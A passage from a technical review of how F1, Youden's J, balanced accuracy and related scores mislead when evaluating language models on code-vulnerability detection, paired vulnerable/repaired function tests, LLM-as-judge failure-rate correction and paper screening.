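| Skewed | 23.7 | 57.9 | 115 | 162 |
| Equal numbers | 17.2 | 78.3 | 554 | 5,204 |

The copy trained on skewed data has the higher F1 because it makes fewer errors per hit, even though it misses five out of six vulnerable functions. The other copy finds nearly five times as many vulnerable functions but raises 32 times as many false alarms. It is the better choice only if missing a vulnerable function does more harm than about 11 false alarms.

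The two copies are about equally good at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones. Under the equal-variance normal model used earlier for sarcasm, the average scores of the two classes are 1.5 standard deviations apart for one copy and 1.6 for the other. Most of the difference in their results comes from how readily they answer yes, which a different cut-off could change without retraining.

With these error rates, the two copies' F1 ranking would reverse at about 4.9 per cent positives. The copy trained on skewed data would score higher at BigVul's 4.5 per cent, and the other would score higher at DiverseVul's 5.4 per cent.

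Li and colleagues argue that F1 tends to favour models with skewed training. On the PrimeVul functions, three of the five small models did have a higher F1 after skewed training. On the newer test set, where 2.5 per cent of functions were vulnerable, all five had a higher F1 after balanced training. PDBERT scored 7.45 there with skewed training and 14.18 with balanced training, whereas on PrimeVul, at nearly the same prevalence, it had scored higher with skewed training. With skewed training, it raised no false alarms on the newer functions but found only 25 of the 646 vulnerable ones.

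### One task at two mixes

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (Shu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on functions in seven programming languages, first with equal numbers of vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions and then with 16.8 per cent vulnerable. In the balanced set, the non-vulnerable functions are repaired versions of vulnerable ones.

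Two systems had almost the same F1 in the even version. CodeT5P, a small model of code, scored 0.708, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, fine-tuned and given three worked examples in each prompt, scored 0.707. CodeT5P found 95 per cent of the vulnerable functions but also flagged 75 per cent of the repaired ones. GPT-4o found 67 per cent of the vulnerable functions and flagged 23 per cent of the repaired ones. Their F1 scores were so close because both made about 0.83 errors for each vulnerable function they found, but CodeT5P had an MCC of 0.29 and GPT-4o had 0.44.

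UniXcoder came first on the version with 16.8 per cent positives, with an F1 of 0.46. The table compares the reported scores with those the models would have had if nothing but the class mix had changed.

| System | F1, even | F1 expected at 16.8% | F1 reported at 16.8% | Youden's J, even | Youden's J at 16.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Text-Embedding-3-Large | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
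| UniXcoder | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| CodeT5P | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

GPT-4o's J fell and the J of every other model in the table rose, so something other than prevalence must have changed. If the error rates had stayed the same, GPT-4o would have led by a wide margin.

To get more negatives, Shu and colleagues added functions that were unchanged in the commits they examined. These may do something entirely different from the vulnerable functions, whereas a repaired function may differ from its vulnerable version by a single line. Repaired versions make up at most a fifth of the negatives in the larger dataset, and it isn't clear whether any remained.

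They also created training data with the same skew and trained the models on it. The models could then learn what distinguishes functions that needed a security fix from those that nobody had to change. Some of those differences, such as length or subject, may have nothing to do with the flaw.

Text-Embedding-3-Large benefited most. This OpenAI model turns a whole function into a list of numbers, from which a small classifier then predicts the label. A one-line repair probably changes those numbers very little, so it is no surprise that the classifier called nearly everything vulnerable in the even version. Shu and colleagues report that its area under the ROC curve rose from 0.50, the level of chance, to 0.68. That area would not change if only the class mix did. (The reported areas match balanced accuracy almost exactly, so they seem to come from the final yes-or-no answers rather than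 from the model's scores. The first figure may therefore hide some ability to rank functions.)

GPT-4o's fall may have a different cause. For each test function, the prompt included the three most similar functions from the training data, with their labels. Shu and colleagues split the even dataset at random within each language, so the most similar function would often be the repaired or vulnerable version of the same code, with the opposite label. A model that copied the label of its closest example would then usually be wrong. This fits the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo without fine-tuning, where adding examples lowered accuracy from 48 to 36 per cent. The fine-tuned GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 59 to 72 per cent with examples, perhaps because it compared the two versions. Unchanged functions have no other version to compare, so the examples would be less useful in the larger dataset. Shu and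 colleagues did not test this explanation.

Rare positives do not always mean a low F1. Shu and colleagues also gave models a function known to be vulnerable and asked which lines contained the flaw. Only 2.7 per cent of lines did, yet the fine-tuned GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.66, because it wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of the others. Flagging every line would have scored 0.05. This was a different and in some ways easier task, since the model was told that there was a flaw to find.

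### Negatives from whole programs

Even a test set with 2.5 per cent positives may contain a far higher share of vulnerable functions than a real program. In *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (2024), Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues took their negatives from the entire code of ten projects, including Linux and the Chromium browser. Their test set has 1,110 vulnerable functions and 913,249 others, so positives make up 0.12 per cent of it. They call the others "uncertain" because some may contain undiscovered flaws.

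They first trained LineVul, a detector built on a small model called CodeBERT, on BigVul. On BigVul's own test data, it had a recall of 84 per cent and an F1 of 90. On the whole programs, recall rose to 90 per cent, but F1 fell to 2 because LineVul raised 114,629 false alarms, more than 100 for each vulnerable function it found.

The rarity of vulnerable functions explains less than half of this fall. LineVul's false-positive rate was roughly 0.2 per cent on BigVul but around 12 per cent on the whole programs. If the rate had stayed at 0.2 per cent, LineVul's F1 on the whole programs would have been about 53. Chakraborty and colleagues examined the false alarms and found that the detectors relied on particular words in the code. This might have worked well enough on the safe functions in BigVul, but not on the far more varied code of entire projects.

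The training mix made a large difference here too. After training on whole programs with their natural mix of vulnerable and safe functions, LineVul found no vulnerable functions, for an F1 of 0 and an accuracy of 99 per cent. After training on equal numbers of each from the same programs, it had a recall of 99 per cent, a precision of 11 per cent and an F1 of 20. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 1 per cent, so LineVul was much better at recognising safe functions from whole programs once it had trained on others like them. However, the paper also gives this version an ROC area of 51, which is too low to be possible with those error rates, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

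The BigVul scores also call for some caution. CodeBERT scored 63 on BigVul when Ding and colleagues fine-tuned it, 27 points below LineVul's score in this study. The two teams may have prepared the data differently, and scores on BigVul evidently depend on such details.

### Which mix to test

Li and colleagues avoided balanced test sets because such sets make false alarms look less common than they are. With equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, 60 per cent of the functions GPT-4o Mini flagged would be vulnerable, but on the actual test set only 4 per cent were.

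Shu and colleagues defend the even mix as a controlled way to compare models, in which the effect of one class being rare can't be mistaken for a model's lack of ability. They use the skewed version to also test how the models would behave in practice.

Both arguments are sound, but neither mix does everything its supporters want. A prevalence of 2.5 or 16.8 per cent depends on how many safe functions the researchers chose to collect, so the number of false alarms is more realistic than with an even split, but still not realistic. The fine-tuned PDBERT raised about 11 false alarms per hit on the 2.5 per cent test set. At the 0.12 per cent found in whole programs, the same error rates would produce about 245. An even mix doesn't guarantee a fair comparison of F1 scores, as the tie between CodeT5P and GPT-4o shows.

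Li and colleagues have a better way to compare models, which is to keep the skewed test set and use balanced accuracy as the main score. This gives both classes equal weight without discarding data.

Researchers can also test a model at several ratios of vulnerable to safe functions. *R2Vul* (Weyssow, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method that trains small models to explain their verdicts, and reports that it coped better than two standard ways of fine-tuning when vulnerable functions were rare. If researchers change the ratio only by adding or removing safe functions at random, though, the new F1 follows from the old error rates and they learn nothing more about the model. They would learn more by keeping the trained model the same and changing where the safe functions come from. A model might clear most functions from elsewhere in a program but flag nearly every repaired one,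 and a single false-positive rate for the whole test set would hide this.

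## Vulnerable functions paired with their repairs

Ding and colleagues released PrimeVul with a separate paired test. Each vulnerable function comes with its repaired version, and the two share at least 80 per cent of their text. A model classifies each function separately and gets credit for the pair only if it flags the vulnerable one and not the repaired one. The test was meant to show whether models detect the flaw itself or merely react to the kind of code around it. Ding and colleagues describe 564 test pairs, but the released set that later researchers used has 435, according to *VulTriage* (2026).

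### Four outcomes and a model that guesses

A pair counts as correct if the model flags only the vulnerable function, and as reversed if it flags only the repaired one. In the remaining pairs, the model flags both functions or neither.

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, calculated the scores a model would get by guessing. Their guessing model flags each function independently with probability p, regardless of its code. In each pair, it flags only the vulnerable function with probability p(1 − p), only the repaired one with probability p(1 − p), both with probability p², and neither with probability (1 − p)². Recall (r) and the false-positive rate (f) both equal p, so the equal-class formula for F1, 2r / (r + 1 + f), becomes 2p / (1 + 2p).

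| Probability of flagging | F1 | Correct | Reversed | Both flagged | Both cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 9% | 9% | 1% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 9% | 9% | 81% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A model that guesses gets its highest F1 by flagging every function as vulnerable, but then it gets no pair right. The share of correct pairs can also reward guessing, since a coin flip gets 25 per cent of pairs right. However, whatever share of functions a guesser flags, on average it gets as many pairs right as it reverses by flagging only the repaired function.

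Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones and call the result the net score. This equals Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. Recall is the share of pairs that are correct or both flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share that are reversed or both flagged, so the both-flagged pairs cancel.

Reversed pairs suggest that GPT-4, with step-by-step reasoning, was probably a little better than guessing in the original PrimeVul study, although Ding and colleagues concluded that it could not outperform random guessing. They based this on correct pairs, of which GPT-4 got 12.9 per cent and random guessing got 22.7 per cent. GPT-4 got fewer pairs right because it gave both functions the same answer 79 per cent of the time. But it also reversed only 8.3 per cent of pairs, while random guessing reversed 24.7 per cent.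 GPT-4 had 73 correct pairs and 47 reversed ones, a gap that luck alone would produce about one time in 50.

A model that flags few functions also can't get many pairs right. After training on PrimeVul, where vulnerable functions are rare, StarCoder2 cleared both functions in 88 per cent of pairs and got 2.3 per cent of pairs right. It flagged about 10 per cent of the vulnerable functions, so even if it had cleared every repaired function, it could have got only about 10 per cent of pairs right.

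### High F1 with few correct pairs

Cichoń and Dmitruk gave seven models the same prompt, asked about each function three times and took the majority answer. They used five published sets of pairs, including PrimeVul, and a pooled set of 5,705 pairs that they assembled partly from PrimeVul. The table shows the results on 1,000 pairs from the pooled set.

| Model | F1 | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Youden's J |
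|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.672 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.09 |
| **Flag everything** | 0.667 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.667 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.661 | 17.3% | 67.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.628 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.608 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.590 | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.10 |
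| Qwen3-Coder | 0.524 | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 0.07 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1, but its score is only slightly higher than flagging every function would give. It flagged 93 per cent of the vulnerable functions and 84 per cent of the repaired ones. Grok 4.3 has almost the same F1 but got more than twice as many pairs right.

The pattern holds across all six sets, which give 42 combinations of model and set. F1 has a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both functions (1 would mean that both measures rank the combinations identically). Its correlation with the share of correct pairs is only 0.16 (95 per cent interval −0.16 to 0.46). The 0.86 is partly due to arithmetic, because when J is small, F1 on balanced data must be close to the guesser's 2p / (1 + 2p), which rises with the flag rate.

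The share of correct pairs can mislead too. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gets more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8, but it also reverses six times as many, so Opus has the higher J.

Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that F1 measures the flag rate more than it measures the model. The flag rate is arguably a property of the model too, but it may also depend on the wording of the question, and they tried only one prompt. A moderator or developer could ask the model for fewer alarms, but an instruction is unlikely to make it recognize flaws if it lacks that ability.

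They also tested 61 open models, with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, on the same 1,000 pairs. The difference between correct and reversed pairs was too small to distinguish from zero for 37 of them, but for none of the seven models in the table. Those 37 had flag rates from 3 to 100 per cent. Some of them could still have a slight ability, with a J of about 0.04. Seven models with special training in security did no better, with J between −0.03 and 0.04. The best open model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6, matched Grok 4.3 at 0.22.

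Nearly all the models gave both functions in a pair the same answer more often than they would have by guessing independently. Qwen3-Coder flagged 48 per cent of functions. Independent guesses at that rate would have flagged both functions in about 23 per cent of pairs, but the model flagged both in 41 per cent. This is why 65 of the 68 models got fewer pairs right than a coin flip would, although many of them scored better than chance on J.

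Cichoń and Dmitruk's claim that the text common to both functions determines the verdicts fits most of the open models but is too strong for the best ones. Opus 4.8 gave the two functions different answers in only a fifth of pairs, but in nine out of ten of those pairs it correctly identified which function was vulnerable. Grok 4.3 gave different answers in 29 per cent of pairs and was right in 87 per cent of those.

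Technical details of the test explain little of this. Some researchers have another language model read each answer and decide what the verdict was. This method changed the share of correct pairs by only 0.1 percentage points for the median model, though by as much as 17 points for a few whose explanations contradicted their stated verdicts. With an output limit of 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), GPT-5.2 ran out of room before giving a verdict in 19 per cent of its answers, but raising the limit to 32,768 tokens increased its share of correct pairs only from 6.7 to 8.9 per cent. With only 90 pairs, that change could easily be chance.

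### A probe on the models' activations

A model might represent the difference between two functions internally without using it in its answer. To check for this, Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing the code). They then counted how often the probe scored the vulnerable function in a pair higher than its repair, using software projects left out of the probe's training data.

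Length is an obvious shortcut because repairs tend to add code. The repaired function is longer in 87.5 per cent of pairs, so picking the shorter function as the vulnerable one would beat every probe. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore looked separately at the 564 pairs whose functions differed in length by less than 5 per cent. Across 67 models, the median probe ranked 78 per cent of these pairs correctly, compared with 64 per cent for a classifier based on weighted word counts.

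The researchers scored the written verdicts of six of the open models in the same way, counting half a point when both functions in a pair got the same answer. The verdicts scored between 50 and 57 per cent across all 1,000 pairs, while probes on the same six models scored 81 or 82 per cent.

So the text of a function contains clues to its label, but the models make little use of them in their answers. There is only weak evidence that the models can distinguish the safe function from the vulnerable one. On the 125 pairs in which the repair made the function shorter, the median probe was right only 55 per cent of the time. It had apparently learned to recognize the sort of code that repairs add, rather than flaws. The probe also learned from labelled examples, which the models did not get, and it had to rank two functions, which is easier than judging one.

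Cichoń and Dmitruk did not run two experiments that would help. Changing the activations along the direction the probe found would show whether the model's verdict depends on that direction. Probing an untrained network of the same design would show how much of the signal comes from the code rather than from what the model learned.

### Repaired functions with other flaws

The paired test treats the repaired function as safe, but a repair usually fixes one flaw and may leave others. In *Security Is Relative*, Wang and Huang (2026) found a function from the programming language mruby that appears nearly unchanged in two PrimeVul pairs. It is the safe half of one pair because developers had fixed one flaw, and the vulnerable half of the other because a different flaw remained. A model that sees only the function can hardly get both pairs right. Wang and Huang found ten such conflicts, though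 the two functions are more alike in some than in others.

They also looked at 97 repaired functions that were labelled safe but that their system had flagged as vulnerable, and judged that 17 raised genuine security concerns. In one of these, from the emulator QEMU, the developers had left a comment saying that the code still needed to detect a buffer that was too short.

*SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how much this matters. In its system, one agent searches a function for exploitable lines and a second checks each one. Both can read the rest of the program. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the system flagged 187 of 200 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul and 108 of the 200 repaired versions. It flagged only the vulnerable version in 84 pairs (42 per cent) and only the repaired version in five.

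Pinzger and colleagues then scored the same answers by a more lenient rule that considered the explanations. An alarm on a repaired function counted as false only if the explanation pointed to the flaw that developers had fixed. A vulnerable function counted as found only if the explanation was right. The share of correct pairs rose from 42 to 75.5 per cent. The published scores imply that only 18 or 19 of the 108 flagged repairs were still false alarms under this rule. In the other 90 or so, the explanation pointed to something other than the fixed flaw.

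Nobody checked whether those other objections were valid. If they were, the ordinary paired score penalized right answers. If the flaws were imaginary, a developer would still have to spend time on them, and the lenient rule ignores that cost. A fair score is probably somewhere between the two. (A language model judged the explanations, but a model from a different company agreed with it on at least 96 per cent of the verdicts for vulnerable functions.)

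### Systems that do better on the same pairs

Ding and colleagues acknowledged that judging a function without the rest of the program "may be asking an impossible question", and the hand checks of vulnerable functions in the previous section support this. Several systems from 2026 give models more information. *AEGIS* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) traces suspicious variables through the rest of the program. It got 122 of the 435 pairs right, or 28 per cent, while the best rival system tested got 96. *CLEAR* (Yun, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) retrieves the causes and repairs of similar past flaws, then has several agents debate the verdict. *VulTriage* adds descriptions of the code's structure and of common kinds of flaw. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses three agents that look for broken coding rules, resemblances to past flaws and possible attacks,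 and then debate.

The table compares most of these systems with two of the single models on PrimeVul pairs. Some of the J and F1 values come from the published rates.

| System | Correct pairs | Youden's J | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, function only | 8% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Grok 4.3, function only | 18% | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Yun and colleagues, with GPT-5 Mini | 27% | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| *VulTriage*, with GPT-4o | 34% | 0.27 | 0.69 |
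| Peng and colleagues | 40% | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Pinzger and colleagues, with Opus 5.5 | 42% | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Wang and Huang | 64% | 0.63 | 0.83 |

Yun and colleagues' system has a lower F1 than a coin flip (0.50), yet its J is nearly three times that of GPT-5.2. The system flags few functions, so it misses most of the vulnerable ones, but it flags vulnerable functions almost three times as often as repaired ones.

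They also ran it with GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which each got about 19 per cent of pairs right. GPT-4o Mini reversed 9 per cent and Gemini reversed 22 per cent, so only GPT-4o Mini did better than guessing.

Wang and Huang's 64 per cent is for a different task. Before the judging, one model reads both functions, the public description of the flaw and the developers' note about the repair. Another writes a rule that the repaired function should satisfy and the vulnerable one should break, and a third checks each function against the rule. Wang and Huang argue that this doesn't leak the answer, because the checking model never sees the two functions together. But someone looking for an unknown flaw has no repair to base the rule on, an objection that Pinzger and colleagues also make.

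Without the rule, the same 9-billion-parameter model got 19.9 per cent of pairs right, even though it was reading code that another model, which could see both versions, had trimmed. It could usually tell whether code followed a rule when given that rule in writing, so much of the difficulty in the ordinary test must lie in working out which rule matters.

The benefit of access to the rest of the program is harder to judge. Peng and colleagues used older models without that access and did about as well as Pinzger and colleagues. At a lower effort setting, Opus 5.5 got 39 per cent of pairs right with only a handful of searches per function, while DeepSeek V4.1 got 29.5 per cent with 25 to 33 searches in each stage. Pinzger and colleagues did not run Opus 5.5 on the functions alone, so its lead over the single models could be mostly because it is newer.

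### From pairs to whole programs

An agent can be good at finding flaws and still fail most pairs. In 146 of the 200 vulnerable functions, Opus 5.5 identified a line that an attacker could exploit and gave an explanation that the judge accepted. The flaws came from real software, and the agents saw neither the public description nor the repair. About two thirds of the flaws became public in 2021 or 2022, so the model may have seen some of them in training. But a model that remembered the repairs would probably not have flagged so many repaired functions.

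The paired score counts many correctly flagged vulnerable functions as failures because the system also flagged the repaired versions. That is reasonable for testing whether the model understood the repair, but a developer can learn little from the score about how many flaws the system would find in a program or how many false alarms it would raise.

Pinzger and colleagues estimate the false alarms for a program in which 3 per cent of functions are vulnerable. If the error rates stayed the same, about one in 20 flagged functions would be vulnerable, and F1 would fall from 0.76 to about 0.10. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because ordinary functions may be much easier to recognise as safe than repaired ones. Pinzger and colleagues plan to test this.

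Older tools are a weak baseline. Pinzger and colleagues cite a study in which the best of five conventional code analysers found 31 of 112 known memory bugs, but only 0.24 per cent of its warnings matched a known bug. They estimate that, at 3 per cent prevalence, about 2.4 per cent of the lines their own system reports would be correct.

An agent working on a whole program can also run it and try the attack, which none of these tests allowed. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 30 of them vulnerable. An agent with Opus 5.5's error rates on the pairs would flag 28 of the 30 and about 5,400 others. If it then attacked every flagged function, and the attacks succeeded on half of the 28 vulnerable ones and none of the others, it would report 14 flaws and no false alarms. Its judgments from reading the code would be no more accurate than before, so it would still fail most pairs in a test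 that allowed only reading.

A list of confirmed flaws has the opposite weakness to a paired score. It can show that the agent's reports are correct, but it can't be used to calculate recall, because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains.

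## Judging model outputs and screening research papers

Developers often have one language model judge the outputs of others, for example to count how many of a chatbot's answers break a safety rule. They may never read the flagged answers, because they want a failure rate to compare with another model's. Researchers also use language models to screen papers for systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question. Someone then has to read every paper the model lets through, so a score that suits judging outputs can be a poor guide to how well a model screens papers.

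### How a judge shrinks differences

Let π be the share of a model's answers that really are failures. The judge flags a share r of the failures and wrongly flags a share f of the acceptable answers. The failure rate it reports is its flag rate:

observed rate = rπ + f(1 − π) = f + Jπ

Here J is Youden's J, r − f. Suppose r is 0.8 and f is 0.2, so J is 0.6. A model that fails 10 per cent of the time will appear to fail 26 per cent of the time, and one that fails 20 per cent of the time will appear to fail 32 per cent of the time. The second model fails twice as often as the first but appears to fail only about a quarter more often. Each apparent rate is f plus J times the true rate, so f cancels out in the difference and the true gap of 10 points shrinks to 6.

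The observed rate is too high when positives are rare and too low when they are common. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that accepts 90 per cent of correct answers (the positive class) and 30 per cent of wrong ones. It overrates models whose true accuracy is below 75 per cent and underrates those above that. A model with a true accuracy of 40 per cent would appear to have 54 per cent, and one with 95 per cent would appear to have 87 per cent.

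### Correcting the observed rate

Solving the formula for π gives the true rate:

π = (observed rate − f) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. It turns the 26 and 32 per cent back into 10 and 20. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the correction can be used only if the judge does better than guessing, meaning that J is above zero.

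People have to label some answers by hand to estimate r and f. Lee and colleagues point out that this labelled sample can have a different share of failures from the answers under test, because r and f are each calculated within one class. People can therefore collect extra failures for the sample when failures are rare. This works only if the judge's verdict depends on nothing about an answer except whether it is a failure.

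The correction also divides the errors in the observed rate by J, and it adds the uncertainty about r and f. Suppose the judge reads 1,000 answers from the model that fails 10 per cent of the time, and people have labelled 100 failures and 100 acceptable answers. Lee and colleagues' formula gives the corrected rate a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, which makes the rate nearly useless. Uncertainty about f accounts for 86 per cent of the variance, because most of the model's answers are acceptable. With 1,000 labelled acceptable answers, the standard error would be 3.1 points. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample first, then labelling more of whichever class contributes more uncertainty.

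*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar comments. Its judge flagged 61 of 70 similar pairs and 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, so f is about 3.2 per cent. If the judge flagged 5 per cent of pairs, the corrected rate would be 2.2 per cent. But with only three errors in 94 pairs, f could be from about 1 to 9 per cent. If it were 5 per cent or more, there might be no similar pairs at all in this example. The paper accounts for this uncertainty in its confidence intervals and sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate is below 3.2 per cent.

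### When the judge treats models differently

Using the same r and f for every model can't change the ranking, because the correction subtracts the same number from every observed rate and divides by the same J. If the judge is harsher on one model than on another, the correction enlarges the resulting error.

Suppose the judge in the first example wrongly flags 30 per cent of the better model's acceptable answers instead of 20. That model's observed failure rate rises from 26 to 35 per cent, so it looks worse than the other model, whose rate is 32 per cent. Correcting both rates with an f of 0.2 gives 25 and 20 per cent, which widens the better model's apparent deficit from three points to five.

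Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case like this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked the answers of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points of accuracy.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen | True lead | Judge's raw lead | Lead after shared correction |
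|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |

Gemma 3 was the better model in biology, but both judges rated it well below the other model. The correction made the error 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4. None of the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the last two columns contained the true lead, so reporting an interval would not have revealed the error.

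Estimating r and f separately for each model removes the assumption but requires more labelling. It didn't help much in biology, where J on Gemma 3 was close to zero. With Mistral Large as judge, the interval for the corrected lead ran from −64 to +53 points. A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the model's accuracy on a hand-labelled sample of its own answers and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust that figure, giving them less weight the worse the judge is. It put Gemma 3 ahead in biology, though by about 14 points instead of 4.8, and its estimates for maths were within about a point of the truth.

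Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with a confidence interval for the difference between models. A large difference is a good reason to distrust a shared correction, but a small one is not enough to justify it. In maths, the difference could have been due to chance, and the corrected leads were still wrong.

### Choosing a judge

*Balanced Accuracy*, by researchers at Meta, uses the shrinking of differences to argue that developers should choose the judge with the highest J, or equivalently the highest balanced accuracy. One of its examples compares two judges on 1,000 answers, 83 of which violate a policy.

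| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found (of 83) | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms (of 917) | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| MCC | 0.43 | 0.42 |

Judge 2 has higher accuracy and F1, but judge 1 would preserve 61 per cent of a true difference between two models, compared with 49 per cent for judge 2. The paper concludes that judge 1 is the better choice.

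That argument leaves out chance variation. Judge 1 flags 19.6 per cent of answers and judge 2 flags 11.6 per cent, and a rate nearer to one half varies more from sample to sample. Whether a comparison can detect a small difference depends on the ratio of the observed gap to this variation. That ratio is proportional to J / √(q(1 − q)), where q is the flag rate, and at a given failure rate it puts judges in the same order as MCC. The two judges' MCCs are 0.427 and 0.423, so they would need almost the same number of answers to tell apart two models that fail about 8 per cent of the time. Judge 1 does have an advantage for models that fail more often. At a failure rate of around 30 per cent, it would need 18 per cent fewer answers than judge 2.

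In the paper's other example, 200 of 1,000 answers are violations. One judge finds 50 of them with 20 false alarms, and a second finds 40 with no false alarms. The paper ranks the first judge higher because its balanced accuracy is 0.61, against 0.60 for the second. But the first judge would need about a third more answers to detect the same small difference between models, so balanced accuracy seems to favor the wrong judge.

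The paper also reports a simulation of 100,000 contests, each with three judges and five models whose violation rates lay between 1 and 50 per cent. The best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best one in 75 per cent of contests, compared with 71 per cent for macro-F1, 68 per cent for accuracy and 62 per cent for F1. On average, the share of correctly ordered pairs was 3.3 percentage points lower for the judge chosen by balanced accuracy than for the best judge, and 9.4 points lower for the judge chosen by F1.

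This is good evidence against using F1 to choose among very different judges. However, the simulation drew recall and the false-positive rate at random between 0 and 1, so half the judges were worse than guessing. Developers are more likely to choose between judges that all work fairly well, as in the two examples, and the advantage of balanced accuracy could be much smaller in those cases.

### SummaC and RELIC

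Balanced accuracy is also useful when a benchmark combines datasets with different class mixes. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SUMMAC*, assembled six datasets for testing systems that judge whether a summary agrees with the document it summarizes. The share of the positive class, "consistent", ranges from 6.6 to 90.6 per cent across the datasets, so they chose balanced accuracy as the main score.

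| Dataset | Consistent summaries | F1 of always "consistent" | Balanced accuracy of the best system overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polytope | 6.6% | 0.12 | 62.7% |
| XSumFaith | 10.2% | 0.19 | 66.4% |
| FRANK | 33.2% | 0.50 | 81.6% |
| CoGenSumm | 49.8% | 0.66 | 64.7% |
| FactCC | 85.0% | 0.92 | 89.5% |
| SummEval | 90.6% | 0.95 | 81.7% |

The best system averaged 74.4 per cent. A system that classified that share of each class correctly in every dataset would have an F1 of 0.28 on Polytope and 0.84 on SummEval. An average of F1 scores would therefore depend partly on how the datasets' creators collected and labelled their summaries. For example, SummEval's summaries count as consistent only if every annotator gave them full marks.

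The six balanced accuracy results are not equally reliable. Polytope's test set has only about 42 consistent summaries, so recall on them is very uncertain. Laban and colleagues also set a separate cut-off for each dataset, using labelled examples from it. Someone with summaries from a new source and no labels could not do this and might get worse results.

Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, weighted the classes equally for a different reason. In their benchmark, a model is given the rules of an invented grammar and must decide whether a string of symbols follows them, and a program can check every answer. Valid strings are somewhat scarcer than invalid ones because some grammars can't produce enough strings of every length. The models have no information about this imbalance, so Petty and colleagues wanted a score that penalizes any unjustified preference for one answer.

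In tests from spring 2025, GPT-4.1 nano and the larger GPT-4.1 had almost the same class-balanced accuracy, 54.1 and 53.9 per cent, but favoured opposite answers. GPT-4.1 nano labelled nearly all of the longest strings valid, while GPT-4.1 labelled most strings of any length invalid. On a test set made up mostly of invalid strings, plain accuracy would have made GPT-4.1 look far better than nano. Weighting valid and invalid strings equally puts both models near the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but Petty and colleagues could see which answer each model favoured only from the separate accuracies for the two classes.

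OpenAI's o3 did best, at 70.4 per cent, with a macro-F1 of 70.1. Three small open models had macro-F1 scores of 30 to 34, about what a model would get by always giving the same answer when the two classes are the same size.

### Screening papers

The usual objection to balanced accuracy, which the Meta researchers acknowledge, is that it understates the work false alarms cause. If a safety team had to read every answer flagged by the researchers' judge 1, it would read 196 answers to find 63 violations. With judge 2, it would read 116 to find 47. The extra reading matters little if the team only wants a failure rate, but it matters a great deal in screening papers, where the point is to save reading. But if the model rejects a relevant paper, the review may miss it altogether, so a miss is usually worse than a false alarm.

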